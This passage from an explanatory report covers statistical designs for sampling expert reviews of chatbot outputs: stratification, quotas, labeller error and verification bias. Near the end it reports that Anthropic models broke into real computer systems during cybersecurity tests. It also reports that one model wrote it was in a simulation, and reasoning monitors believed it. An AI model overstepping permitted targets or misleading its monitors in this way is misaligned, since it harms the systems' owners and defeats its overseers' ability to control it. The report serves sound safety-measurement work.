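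Strata alone cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38% in the preference comparisons and by more than half for most of the AttributedQA systems. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the gain disappeared. Adding the correction to the strata reduced the remaining error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, even with the best possible fixed weights, which the researchers calculated from all the human labels. When they estimated one weight per group from the sampled labels, as a real team would have to, the error rose by 0.2% to 1.0% in all eight preference comparisons.

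They also tried three more flexible corrections, which allow for a curved relation between scores and human labels, on the preference data:

| Bins per group | Error with correction, relative to the same design without it |
|---|---|
| 1 (no score strata) | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.99 to 1.03 |

The correction works well in an unstratified sample but stops working once the sample is stratified, because the strata and the correction use the same scores. Within a narrow bin, the scores are nearly equal, so they can't explain much of the remaining variation.

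The invented service seems to contradict this, since the best weights there reduce the variance by about 24%. The difference is that its strata come from a risk classifier and the correction comes from a separate judge, whose verdicts the strata don't yet reflect. But the team would do much better to put those verdicts into the strata. It could split each risk stratum into outputs that the judge fails and outputs that it passes, making six strata in all:

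| Use of the judge | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.074 | 54 |
| Full correction | 0.26 | 54 |
| Correction with best weights | 0.065 | 54 |
| Correction with best weights and quotas | 0.063 | 29 |
| Six strata, Neyman quotas, no correction | 0.030 | 130 |

The six-stratum design keeps 242, 541 and 1,217 reviews for the three risk levels and gives 23% of each quota to outputs that the judge fails. Among low-risk outputs, experts review 282 of the roughly 9,400 that the judge fails and find about 12 real failures. Without the judge, they would find fewer than one low-risk failure a week. A correction can't find more failures because it changes only the calculation made after the experts finish reviewing. These figures assume that the team knows the judge's error rates when it sets the quotas, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

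### When the judge is confident and wrong

Liu and colleagues also tested quotas based on the judge's scores, with the same ten strata and no correction. Compared with proportional quotas, these changed the mean squared error by between −49.5% and +71.7%. They reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. In the preference comparisons, the effect was small except for a 7% reduction on HelpSteer3 with Qwen as the judge.

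The best and worst results both came from the formula taking labels away from some strata. For the system with the 49.5% reduction, the human labels in the five lowest-scoring strata were all the same, so the labels removed from those strata were not needed. For the system with the 71.7% increase, the judge gave the answers in the top stratum scores of almost 1, meaning near-certainty that the evidence supported them, but people found that 23% of those answers failed. The formula cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5, and its contribution to the variance rose more than sixfold.

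Softening the judge's probabilities to make them less confident, for example by changing 0.8 to 0.67, reduced the error in 20 of the 27 comparisons, while sharpening them raised it in 26. Softening also moved most quotas closer to proportional ones, so the improvement may have come more from cautious quotas than from better probabilities.

How much a team can gain from unequal quotas depends on the data. The best quotas, chosen with perfect knowledge of the human labels, would have reduced the error by only 1% to 3% for AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, but by 8% to 69% for the AttributedQA systems. For the invented service, where failures are rare, the reduction is 63%.

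More elaborate designs also had trouble beating plain strata. Li and colleagues' robust sampling method, which chooses outputs individually, had a lower error than its uniform version for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional quotas in score strata for only four.

Score-based quotas lowered the error for most systems, but they were worse at identifying the best one. With 100 labels per system, they picked the wrong system out of 19 in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas. The best system happened to be one for which score-based quotas raised the error by about half. A team that reviews outputs to choose between two versions of a model should check how often a sampling design picks the better one, as well as how precisely it measures each.

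### Intervals and small strata

Some of the most precise designs gave unreliable confidence intervals. For AttributedQA, Liu and colleagues ran a pilot, then set each final quota to the average of one based on the pilot and one based on the judge's scores. When they pooled all the labels, the averaged quotas gave a lower mean squared error than score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88.09% to 93.54% of repeated samples, depending on the system, compared with 93.75% to 95.08% for score-based quotas alone.

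Pooling pilot and later labels can bias an estimate, but its interval can be unreliable even without bias. With quotas set from the pilot alone and labels combined by an unbiased method, intervals still contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. The estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. Most samples therefore gave an interval that was too narrow, and a few gave one that was far too wide. The invented service's interval is likewise too narrow in most weeks without a low-risk failure.

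Very small strata make this worse. With 100 labels for HelpSteer3, ten bins in each of the four task groups make 40 strata, and 30 of them get only two labels. Five bins per group did slightly better with Qwen as the judge. Their mean squared error was 62.3% of that without score strata, compared with 64.0% for ten bins. The researchers suggest five to ten bins, and fewer for small budgets. Their recommended starting point, proportional quotas in score strata, leaves out the correction.

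### What if the labels themselves are wrong?

All these methods treat the expert's verdict as the truth, but experts make mistakes, and even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with one another. When failures are rare, a labeller who is nearly always right can still produce a badly wrong estimate of how common they are.

Two numbers describe a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the labeller fails, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the labeller fails by mistake. Call them *a* and *b*. If the true prevalence is *p*, the labeller reports a rate of

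*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the invented service's labellers catch 90% of real failures and wrongly fail 1% of harmless outputs. In a million outputs with 3,350 real failures, they would catch 3,015 but also fail about 9,970 harmless outputs. The reported prevalence would be about 1.3%, almost four times the true 0.335%. Better sampling can't remove this error. A stratified sample would only estimate the 1.3% more precisely, and labelling all million outputs would still give 1.3%.

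If the team knows *a* and *b*, it can solve the equation for *p*:

1. Collect the terms that contain *p*: *q* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*.
2. Subtract *b* from both sides and divide by *a* − *b*: *p* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is also used to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. Here it gives (1.298% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.335%, the true value.

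The difficulty is that the team must know the false positive rate very accurately, because the formula subtracts it from a number of nearly the same size:

| False positive rate the team assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.56% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 0.335% |
| 1.2% | 0.11% |
| 1.3% | Slightly below zero |

Sensitivity matters much less. If the team assumed 80% instead of 90%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.38%.

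To keep the false positive rate's contribution to the standard error down to 0.074 percentage points, the team would need to measure that rate using trustworthy verdicts on about 23,000 harmless outputs. With that many trustworthy verdicts on a random sample, it could instead measure prevalence directly, with half that standard error. For rare failures, the correction is therefore practical mainly when the team can measure the labeller's error rates once and reuse them for many weeks. The rates also have to come from outputs similar to the ones being corrected, because a labeller who often makes mistakes on difficult high-risk conversations may almost never make them on recipes.

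In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make the correction more stable when expert labels are scarce. They estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, which they restrict to ranges calculated from the expert-labelled outputs. The ranges narrow as more expert labels arrive. The estimate is biased if the true error rates lie outside these ranges, but Shen and colleagues accept that risk to reduce random variation. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods without strata. A version with separate error rates for each stratum did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. Both versions gained most when there were few expert labels.

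A second reading is a simpler defence against false positives. Suppose another labeller with the same error rates rechecks every output that the first one fails, and only outputs that both fail count as failures. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmless output in 10,000 is counted as a failure, and the reported prevalence is 0.28%. That is somewhat too low, because each labeller also misses some real failures, but far closer to the truth than 1.3%. But two people following the same unclear guideline will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

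Labelling errors also affect comparisons over time. A trend can still be informative if the errors stay the same, but they change when the reviewers change. Meta said in 2025 that changes in how it trained its reviewers had moved its prevalence figures. At the invented service, training that halved the false positive rate to 0.5% would lower the reported prevalence from 1.3% to 0.8%, even though the model had not changed. To check for this, the team could ask the newly trained reviewers to relabel part of an old sample without seeing the earlier verdicts. Because the outputs would be the same, any systematic difference would have to come from the reviewers.

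## Should the budget go to measuring failures or to catching them?

Using a judge's verdicts in the stratification improved both the prevalence estimate and the number of failures found, but measuring failures and catching them still require different allocations of the same reviews. If the invented service draws all 2,000 reviews from the high-risk stratum, the experts find about 400 failures a week but learn nothing about the other 990,000 outputs. With Neyman quotas, they find about 54 a week and can estimate prevalence with a standard error of 0.074 percentage points.

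The value of catching extra failures depends on what the team can do with them. A social network that finds a harmful post can remove it before more people see it, so every catch has some value. A chatbot's user has usually read the response long before an expert does. The team may still be able to act on an account or reach someone at risk, but otherwise a caught failure is mainly useful as an example for engineers. The 300th example of a known problem is much less useful to them than the first example of a new one. Catching failures also can't replace preventing them here, because even 400 failures are only 12% of the week's 3,350.

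### Reserving a share for measurement

The simplest compromise is to divide the budget. One part follows Neyman quotas, and the rest goes to random draws from the high-risk stratum:

| Share for measuring | High / medium / low | Failures found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 / 0 / 0 | 400 | No estimate |
| 10% | 1,824 / 54 / 122 | 365 | 0.219 |
| 25% | 1,561 / 135 / 304 | 314 | 0.139 |
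| 50% | 1,121 / 271 / 608 | 227 | 0.099 |
| 75% | 681 / 406 / 913 | 141 | 0.081 |
| 100% | 242 / 541 / 1,217 | 54 | 0.074 |

An even split finds more failures and gives a more precise estimate than simple random review, which finds about 7 failures and has a standard error of 0.129. Moving the first reviews from measuring to catching reduces precision very little. Cutting the measuring share from 100% to 75% finds 87 more failures and raises the standard error by 0.007 points, while cutting it from 25% to 10% finds 51 more and raises the standard error by 0.080. If the measuring share falls below about 29%, the estimate is less precise than one from 2,000 random reviews.

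These standard errors use all 2,000 verdicts, which is valid only because the catching reviews are also random draws within their stratum. If experts instead choose cases based on user complaints or their own hunches, the team has to leave those cases out of the estimate and rely on the measuring half alone. This raises the standard error from 0.099 to 0.105, an increase small enough to justify letting experienced reviewers choose their own cases.

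### Reading a critical stratum in full

A team can also decide that some outputs are too dangerous to sample and have experts read all of them. Such a stratum adds no sampling error.

In the invented service, the highest of the nine score intervals holds 1,100 outputs, of which 41% are failures. Reviewing all of them finds 451 failures. Neyman's formula divides the remaining 900 reviews into 94 for the rest of the high-risk stratum, 248 for the medium-risk stratum and 558 for the low-risk one. The experts find about 470 failures in total, and the standard error is 0.108. They find twice as many failures as with the even split because the score separates likely failures from unlikely ones even within the high-risk stratum, though the estimate is slightly less precise.

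If a new kind of attack pushed 2,500 outputs into the critical stratum, reading them all would take more than the whole budget. The team can avoid this by defining the stratum by rank, such as the 1,100 highest-scoring outputs of the week, instead of by a fixed score. But if the team promises that a human will read every conversation about an imminent suicide, it can't cap the number of those conversations it reads. It needs separate staff for them, outside the measurement budget.

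### Weighting failures by severity

Both compromises treat catching and measuring as separate jobs. A third approach changes what the team measures. Prevalence counts a mildly rude reply and instructions for a lethal overdose as one failure each. Suppose instead that a failure in stratum *h* does *c*ₕ units of harm. The expected harm per output is then

Σ *W*ₕ*c*ₕ*p*ₕ

Multiplying every verdict in a stratum by *c*ₕ multiplies its standard deviation by *c*ₕ too, so the derivation of Neyman's rule goes through with *c*ₕ*S*ₕ in place of *S*ₕ:

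*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*c*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ⱼ*c*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

If a high-risk failure counts ten times as much as any other, the products are 40,000, 8,955 and 20,120, and the quotas become 1,158, 259 and 583. With these quotas, the standard error of the harm estimate is about 7% of the total harm, compared with 12% under the original Neyman quotas.

These quotas nearly match those of the even split, so a team that gives half its budget to catching failures is acting as if a high-risk failure were about 9 times as bad as any other. Reserving 75% of the budget for measurement implies that it is about 4 times as bad, and reserving 25% implies about 26 times.

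The quotas are sensitive to the weights:

| Weight of a high-risk failure | High / medium / low | Failures found | Standard error of prevalence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 / 541 / 1,217 | 54 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 584 / 436 / 980 | 122 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 1,158 / 259 / 583 | 234 | 0.101 |
| 30 | 1,610 / 120 / 270 | 323 | 0.147 |
| 100 | 1,864 / 42 / 94 | 373 | 0.249 |

Neyman's formula takes the square root of a stratum's estimated failure rate but not of its severity weight, so the same proportional error distorts the quotas more when it is in the weight. Doubling a stratum's weight doubles its sampling rate relative to the others. When opinions about severity differ, a moderate weight is safer. With quotas based on a weight of 10, the standard error of the harm estimate is 16% above the minimum if the right weight is 3 and 11% above it if the right weight is 30. With quotas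 based on a weight of 30, it is about 65% above the minimum if the right weight is 3.

The formula also assumes that all failures in a stratum are equally severe, which is rarely true. Suppose one in ten low-risk failures does 100 units of harm and the other weights stay the same. Harm then varies so much within the low-risk stratum that the best quotas are 117, 26 and 1,857, nearly the reverse of the earlier result. Even with 1,857 low-risk reviews, the experts would see one of the 45 severe failures in only about one week in eleven. No choice of quotas can measure such failures well on this budget, so the team needs a classifier that picks some of them out.

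### Who sets the weights?

Clinicians can say which of two responses to a suicidal user is worse, but they aren't trained to decide how many cases of fraud equal one case of self-harm. Someone accountable for the product has to make that judgment. Outside groups have begun to propose categories. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, McBain and colleagues want future surveillance of AI conversations to separate crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional use. They argue that standard reporting would let regulators compare chatbots. Their tiers describe what each kind of conversation needs, such as reliable escalation in a crisis, and a team would still have to turn them into numbers.

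Even a simple split between higher and lower severity affects what a reported figure means. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That ratio might have been different if the line between higher and lower severity had been drawn elsewhere.

The team should publish the plain failure rate next to the weighted one, whoever chooses the weights. If the invented service lowered the weight of a high-risk failure from 10 to 5, its total harm would fall from 21,350 units to 11,350, even though the model had not changed.

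### Choosing tax audits that also measure the tax gap

Tax authorities have faced the same conflict for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audit programmes to recover unpaid tax and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. Operational audits recover tax by targeting returns that look suspicious, while the National Research Program estimates the gap by auditing a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether a single set of audits could do both.

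They treated the task as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options and sees the results only of those it chose. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows each year:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much tax each return understates.
2. The IRS audits a set number of returns with the highest predictions, without any random draw.
3. A formula rescales the predictions. One setting controls how strongly the highest predictions stand out.
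4. The method groups returns with similar rescaled predictions into strata.
5. For each remaining audit, it picks a stratum with probability proportional to the stratum's average rescaled prediction, then picks a return at random within it.
6. Once the results are in, a Horvitz-Thompson formula estimates the average understatement across all taxpayers.

Another setting gives every stratum a minimum chance of selection, which prevents a few returns from having very large weights. The method thus combines full review of one group with probability sampling of the rest.

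The test used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because the IRS had examined each of those returns almost line by line. Each year the simulated agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it learned the results only after a delay. It chose returns at random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsamples of the data. In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate and spread is its standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true average.

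| Audits chosen | Basis of estimate | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | Sample | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus a random tenth | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same | Random tenth only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
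| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for revenue | Weighted sample | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, for precision | Weighted sample | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Every targeted method recovered more than three times as much as random auditing, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. Their estimates differed far more. Adaptive Bin Sampling was nearly unbiased, and its more precise version had a spread about a third smaller than that of the random tenth used alone. (The 4.3% in that row is chance, because the method is unbiased in theory.)

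Taking bias and spread together, the paper's preferred method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, was typically off by about 25% to 31%, while the model-based estimate with a random tenth was off by about 10%. Henderson and colleagues still reject model-based estimates because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small, and unbiasedness is an IRS priority. The same reasoning applies to any figure a safety team publishes, since a model trained mostly on suspicious cases may misjudge ordinary ones, and only random reviews can show by how much.

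Adaptive Bin Sampling was less precise than random auditing, with at least 1.7 times the spread, whereas the even split in the invented service was more precise than random review. This is probably because understated tax is common. Almost half of the random audits found at least $200, so a random sample was already informative, and moving audits to the most suspicious returns mostly removed information. AI model failures are so rare that a random sample wastes nearly all its reviews, which leaves far more room to improve both the measuring and the catching of failures at once.

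Catching and measuring also help each other over time. The IRS uses its random audits to train the model that selects suspicious returns. In *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits*, Chugg and Ho (2021) studied disease testing in a setting inspired by door-to-door Covid-19 tests. They found that always testing the areas with the highest known risk often did worse than testing at random, because it missed outbreaks in new areas. But in the tax data, always choosing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the predictions were noisy enough to spread the audits around by accident, and they warn that this may not hold with a larger population and budget. New ways of misusing a chatbot can appear within days, so chatbot failures may be more like disease outbreaks than tax returns.

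The tax study also included the burden that an audit places on someone who did nothing wrong. Safety teams tend to leave out this kind of burden, though reading private conversations imposes a similar one. The research team sensibly holds that researchers can spell out the trade-offs in tax audits, but the IRS and the Treasury must decide how to balance them.

### OpenAI's prevalence estimates and hard test sets

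OpenAI's account of sensitive conversations from October 2025 keeps the two aims apart. It estimates how common certain situations are in real traffic, and it tests models on conversations that its staff chose because models handle them badly. OpenAI reported these results for an update to GPT-5:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
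| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Undesired responses on hard automated tests, before and after | 73% to 8% | 23% to 9% | 50% to 3% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians on hard conversations | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The percentages in the first row are small, but Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. The rows for users and messages differ because a user counts once for the week, however many ordinary messages they also send. The columns overlap, since one person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. The first row adds up to 0.37% of users, but the true share with any of these signs could be as low as 0.15%.

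All these prevalence figures describe users in distress. OpenAI reports only the relative fall in the rate of bad responses in real traffic, so readers can't work out how many remained. It doesn't disclose how it sampled the conversations behind the estimates, and it gives no margins of error. It does say that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of rare cases, and that small differences in method can change the figures substantially.

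Clinicians reviewed about 1,800 responses, all from serious situations, with 71% to 77% agreement. That was a sensible use of scarce experts, but the resulting failure rates apply only to those situations.

The hard tests can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the tests were built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. The first model would fail every time on a test made from its own failures, and the second would almost never fail, although users would be equally safe with either.

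### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI later measured how well such tests predict behaviour after release. They compared the tests with a uniform random sample of real conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and used another model to grade it. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

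In 13 cases, pooled over several releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the hard tests did so in 7, about as often as a coin toss would. But the random sample's forecast for GPT-5.4 was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, and it underestimated the rate of one misbehaviour by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a better sampling design would not fix.

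OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) fills some of the gaps in the 2025 account. It reports scores on hard prompts, again with a warning that they do not represent normal traffic, and separately forecasts failure rates from past conversations. It says those conversations were sampled uniformly, after excluding users who had not agreed to this use of their data and conversations with images or other media. The forecast was that, compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of responses, while disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. Automatic graders supplied all these labels, which the card says may be imprecise for rare behaviours. A grader that wrongly failed one harmless response in 5,000 could account for the whole 0.02%.

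Other announcements that year covered only the hard cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not report how often such conversations occur or go wrong.

OpenAI can afford uniform sampling because a model does the grading, but a uniform sample still misses the rarest failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could over-sample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the over-sampling, as a stratified design does. They add that even this would not be enough if a new model had abilities that older conversations never called on.

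## How does the choice of strata bias what gets caught?

A stratified sample can give an unbiased estimate of prevalence and still show the experts a very lopsided selection of failures. With Neyman quotas, an average week at the invented service looks like this:

| Stratum | Failures that occur | Share of all failures | Failures found | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 60% | 48.4 | 89% |
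| Medium risk | 900 | 27% | 5.4 | 10% |
| Low risk | 450 | 13% | 0.6 | 1% |

A high-risk failure is 18 times as likely to reach an expert as a low-risk one. The sampling weights correct the estimate for this by counting each low-risk failure that the experts find as about 740 failures. But the weights don't change which failures the experts find, so an engineer who reads the week's 54 failures sees almost only the kinds that the classifier already recognises.

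The number of failures found is also a poor measure of how well the model performs. If the team moved 500 reviews from the low-risk stratum to the high-risk one, the experts would find about 100 more failures a week, even though the model hadn't changed. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about social networks that publish how many posts they remove. A rise in removals could mean more hate speech, more moderation or a change in the rules.

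### How long can a new kind of failure stay hidden?

Suppose 300 of the 450 low-risk failures are of one kind that nobody at the service has thought of, such as encouraging lonely users to drop their friends. This kind makes up 9% of all failures but only one in 3,000 low-risk outputs. If experts read *n* low-risk outputs, the chance that they see at least one example is

1 − (1 − 1/3,000)ⁿ

| Design | Low-risk reviews a week | Chance of seeing an example in a week | Weeks for a 95% chance |
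|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 1,800 | 45% | 5 |
| Neyman | 1,217 | 33% | 8 |
| Half for measuring, half for catching | 608 | 18% | 15 |
| Small low-risk quota | 100 | 3% | 90 |
| Flagged outputs only | 0 | 0% | Never |

Simple random review does best here, although it is much worse than Neyman allocation at measuring prevalence and at finding failures in general. Neyman allocation moves nearly 600 reviews out of the stratum where this kind of failure occurs. One example may not be enough to notice a pattern, and finding three would take about seven weeks on average with Neyman quotas and 90 weeks with a quota of 100.

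A team that finds no low-risk failures for several weeks might drop the low-risk stratum. Its estimate would then average 0.29% instead of 0.335%, because it would omit 13% of all failures, and the team could not detect the omission from the results. If the team gave the spare reviews to the other two strata, the reported standard error would fall from 0.074 to about 0.03 percentage points, making the biased estimate appear more than twice as precise.

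### Verification bias in medical tests

Medicine has long dealt with a version of this problem called verification bias. Doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients who screen positive and seldom to those who screen negative. Cases that the screening test missed are therefore rarely found, which makes the test look better than it is.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

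| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales each scan-result group up to its full size, which gives an estimated 66.7 of 116.7 cancers caught, or 57%. This is the same calculation as an estimate stratified by scan result.

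The correction depends heavily on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a real study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

They also simulated studies of 5,000 patients to see whether more verification would solve the problem, measuring how well the test ranked sick patients above healthy ones. When 60% of patients had the definitive test but almost none of them had the lowest scores, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When only 10% had it, but were spread much more evenly across the scores, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. A large total number of reviews is therefore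 weak evidence that a safety team can measure well what its classifier misses.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. The problem persists in studies of AI. Of the 13 studies covered in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, only 7 used cancer registries to follow up women who had screened negative. The effect can be large. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, correcting for unverified negatives cut the estimated sensitivity of ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease from 78.8% to 55.6%.

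The simple correction works only if the screening result alone determines who gets the definitive test. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, even the predictive values (the chance of disease given a positive or negative result) become biased when doctors also refer patients for other reasons. For the same reason, the prevalence estimate has to exclude outputs that experts pick because of user complaints.

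### Outputs missing from the frame

No weight can make up for outputs that were never in the sampling frame.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem in 2026 when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and in July it reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

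Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A product team can check for such gaps by comparing its sampling frame with an independent count, such as billing records. Suppose the invented service launches a voice product whose 50,000 weekly conversations go to a separate log, and 1% of them are failures. The true prevalence is now 0.367%, but the estimate stays at 0.335% until somebody notices that the frame's total doesn't match the independent count.

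### Harms that nobody named

A flawed output can be sampled and still pass review because the review form has no category for the flaw. Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. In the company's first published estimates, signs of emotional reliance were about as common among users as signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions would keep changing.

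In the invented service, reviewers who followed a fixed list of harms might mark all 300 failures of the hidden kind as acceptable. The estimate would then average 0.305%, and more reviews would make it more precise without correcting the error. It would be unbiased only as an estimate of the prevalence of listed harms.

Tests can have the same blind spot. Anthropic said it had not anticipated the break-ins in its pre-release tests. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

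#### What tax audits were designed to find

The harm that a score is trained to predict also determines whose failures are found. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then used two estimators, one that should fall below the true disparity and one that should fall above it. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

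Much of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. A largely automated process selected these claimants for audit, and Black claimants were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as non-Black claimants.

Ordinary audits could not explain the gap, because they measure underpayment only on the returns that the IRS chose to examine. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 of the IRS's random research audits to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. A simulated rule that targeted wrongly claimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for these claimants does, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants, while one that targeted the largest total underpayment from any source selected them less often. The largest underpayments tended to come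 from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black.

Changing the target would have uncovered more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more. The choice of target was therefore a policy decision with a large effect on who was caught, even though nobody had put race into the model. A safety team makes a similar decision when it trains its risk score on, for example, forbidden instructions rather than emotional manipulation. Without random reviews, the team can't find out what the other choice would have caught.

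### Scores that are confidently wrong

A score can also have the right target and still fail for one group of users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models, in eleven languages. The test sentences included pairs that used the same slur or swear word, once as an attack and once harmlessly. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones.

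More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated if a report covers only false alarms, because a system that rarely flags anything in a language raises few false alarms there.

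Developers of other moderation models report the same pattern. According to *SingGuard* (2026), several existing models seem accurate outside English because they flag so little, but they miss many harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes errors in both directions. In early tests, the miss rate on harmful prompts translated from English was well above the rate in English. An early version whose only translated training text was harmful learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a danger sign, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

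Both errors change what experts see. Suppose 100 of the invented service's low-risk failures are in Arabic, because the classifier gives every Arabic conversation a low score. Experts would see one of them about every seven weeks. If the classifier worked as well in Arabic as it does overall, they would see about three every two weeks. If the classifier instead puts 10,000 harmless Chinese conversations in the high-risk stratum, the stratum doubles in size, and experts find 24 failures instead of 48 in the same 242 reviews.

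A model's output can also distort its risk score. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the most worrying of its four incidents. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Strata based on their scores would have placed this incident among the low-risk outputs.

#### Looking for unknown unknowns

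Researchers call confident mistakes of this kind unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white or brown cats. The classifier learns to rely on colour, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Looking at its least confident answers won't reveal the problem. But mistakes with a common cause tend to resemble one another, and a search can use that resemblance to find them.

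Their method has two steps:

1. Group the items that the classifier labelled confidently, so that the items in each group have similar features and similar confidence.
2. Check one item from each group, then keep choosing the group with the best combination of mistakes found so far and a bonus for having had few checks.

They tested it on film reviews, sentences labelled as subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. On all four, the grouping concentrated the mistakes well. Entropy, which measures how evenly the mistakes are spread across the groups, was 32% to 37% lower than when they shuffled the items among groups of the same sizes. Grouping by features alone or by confidence alone worked less well. On the pictures, the whole method also searched more efficiently than checking answers at random or checking the least confident ones.

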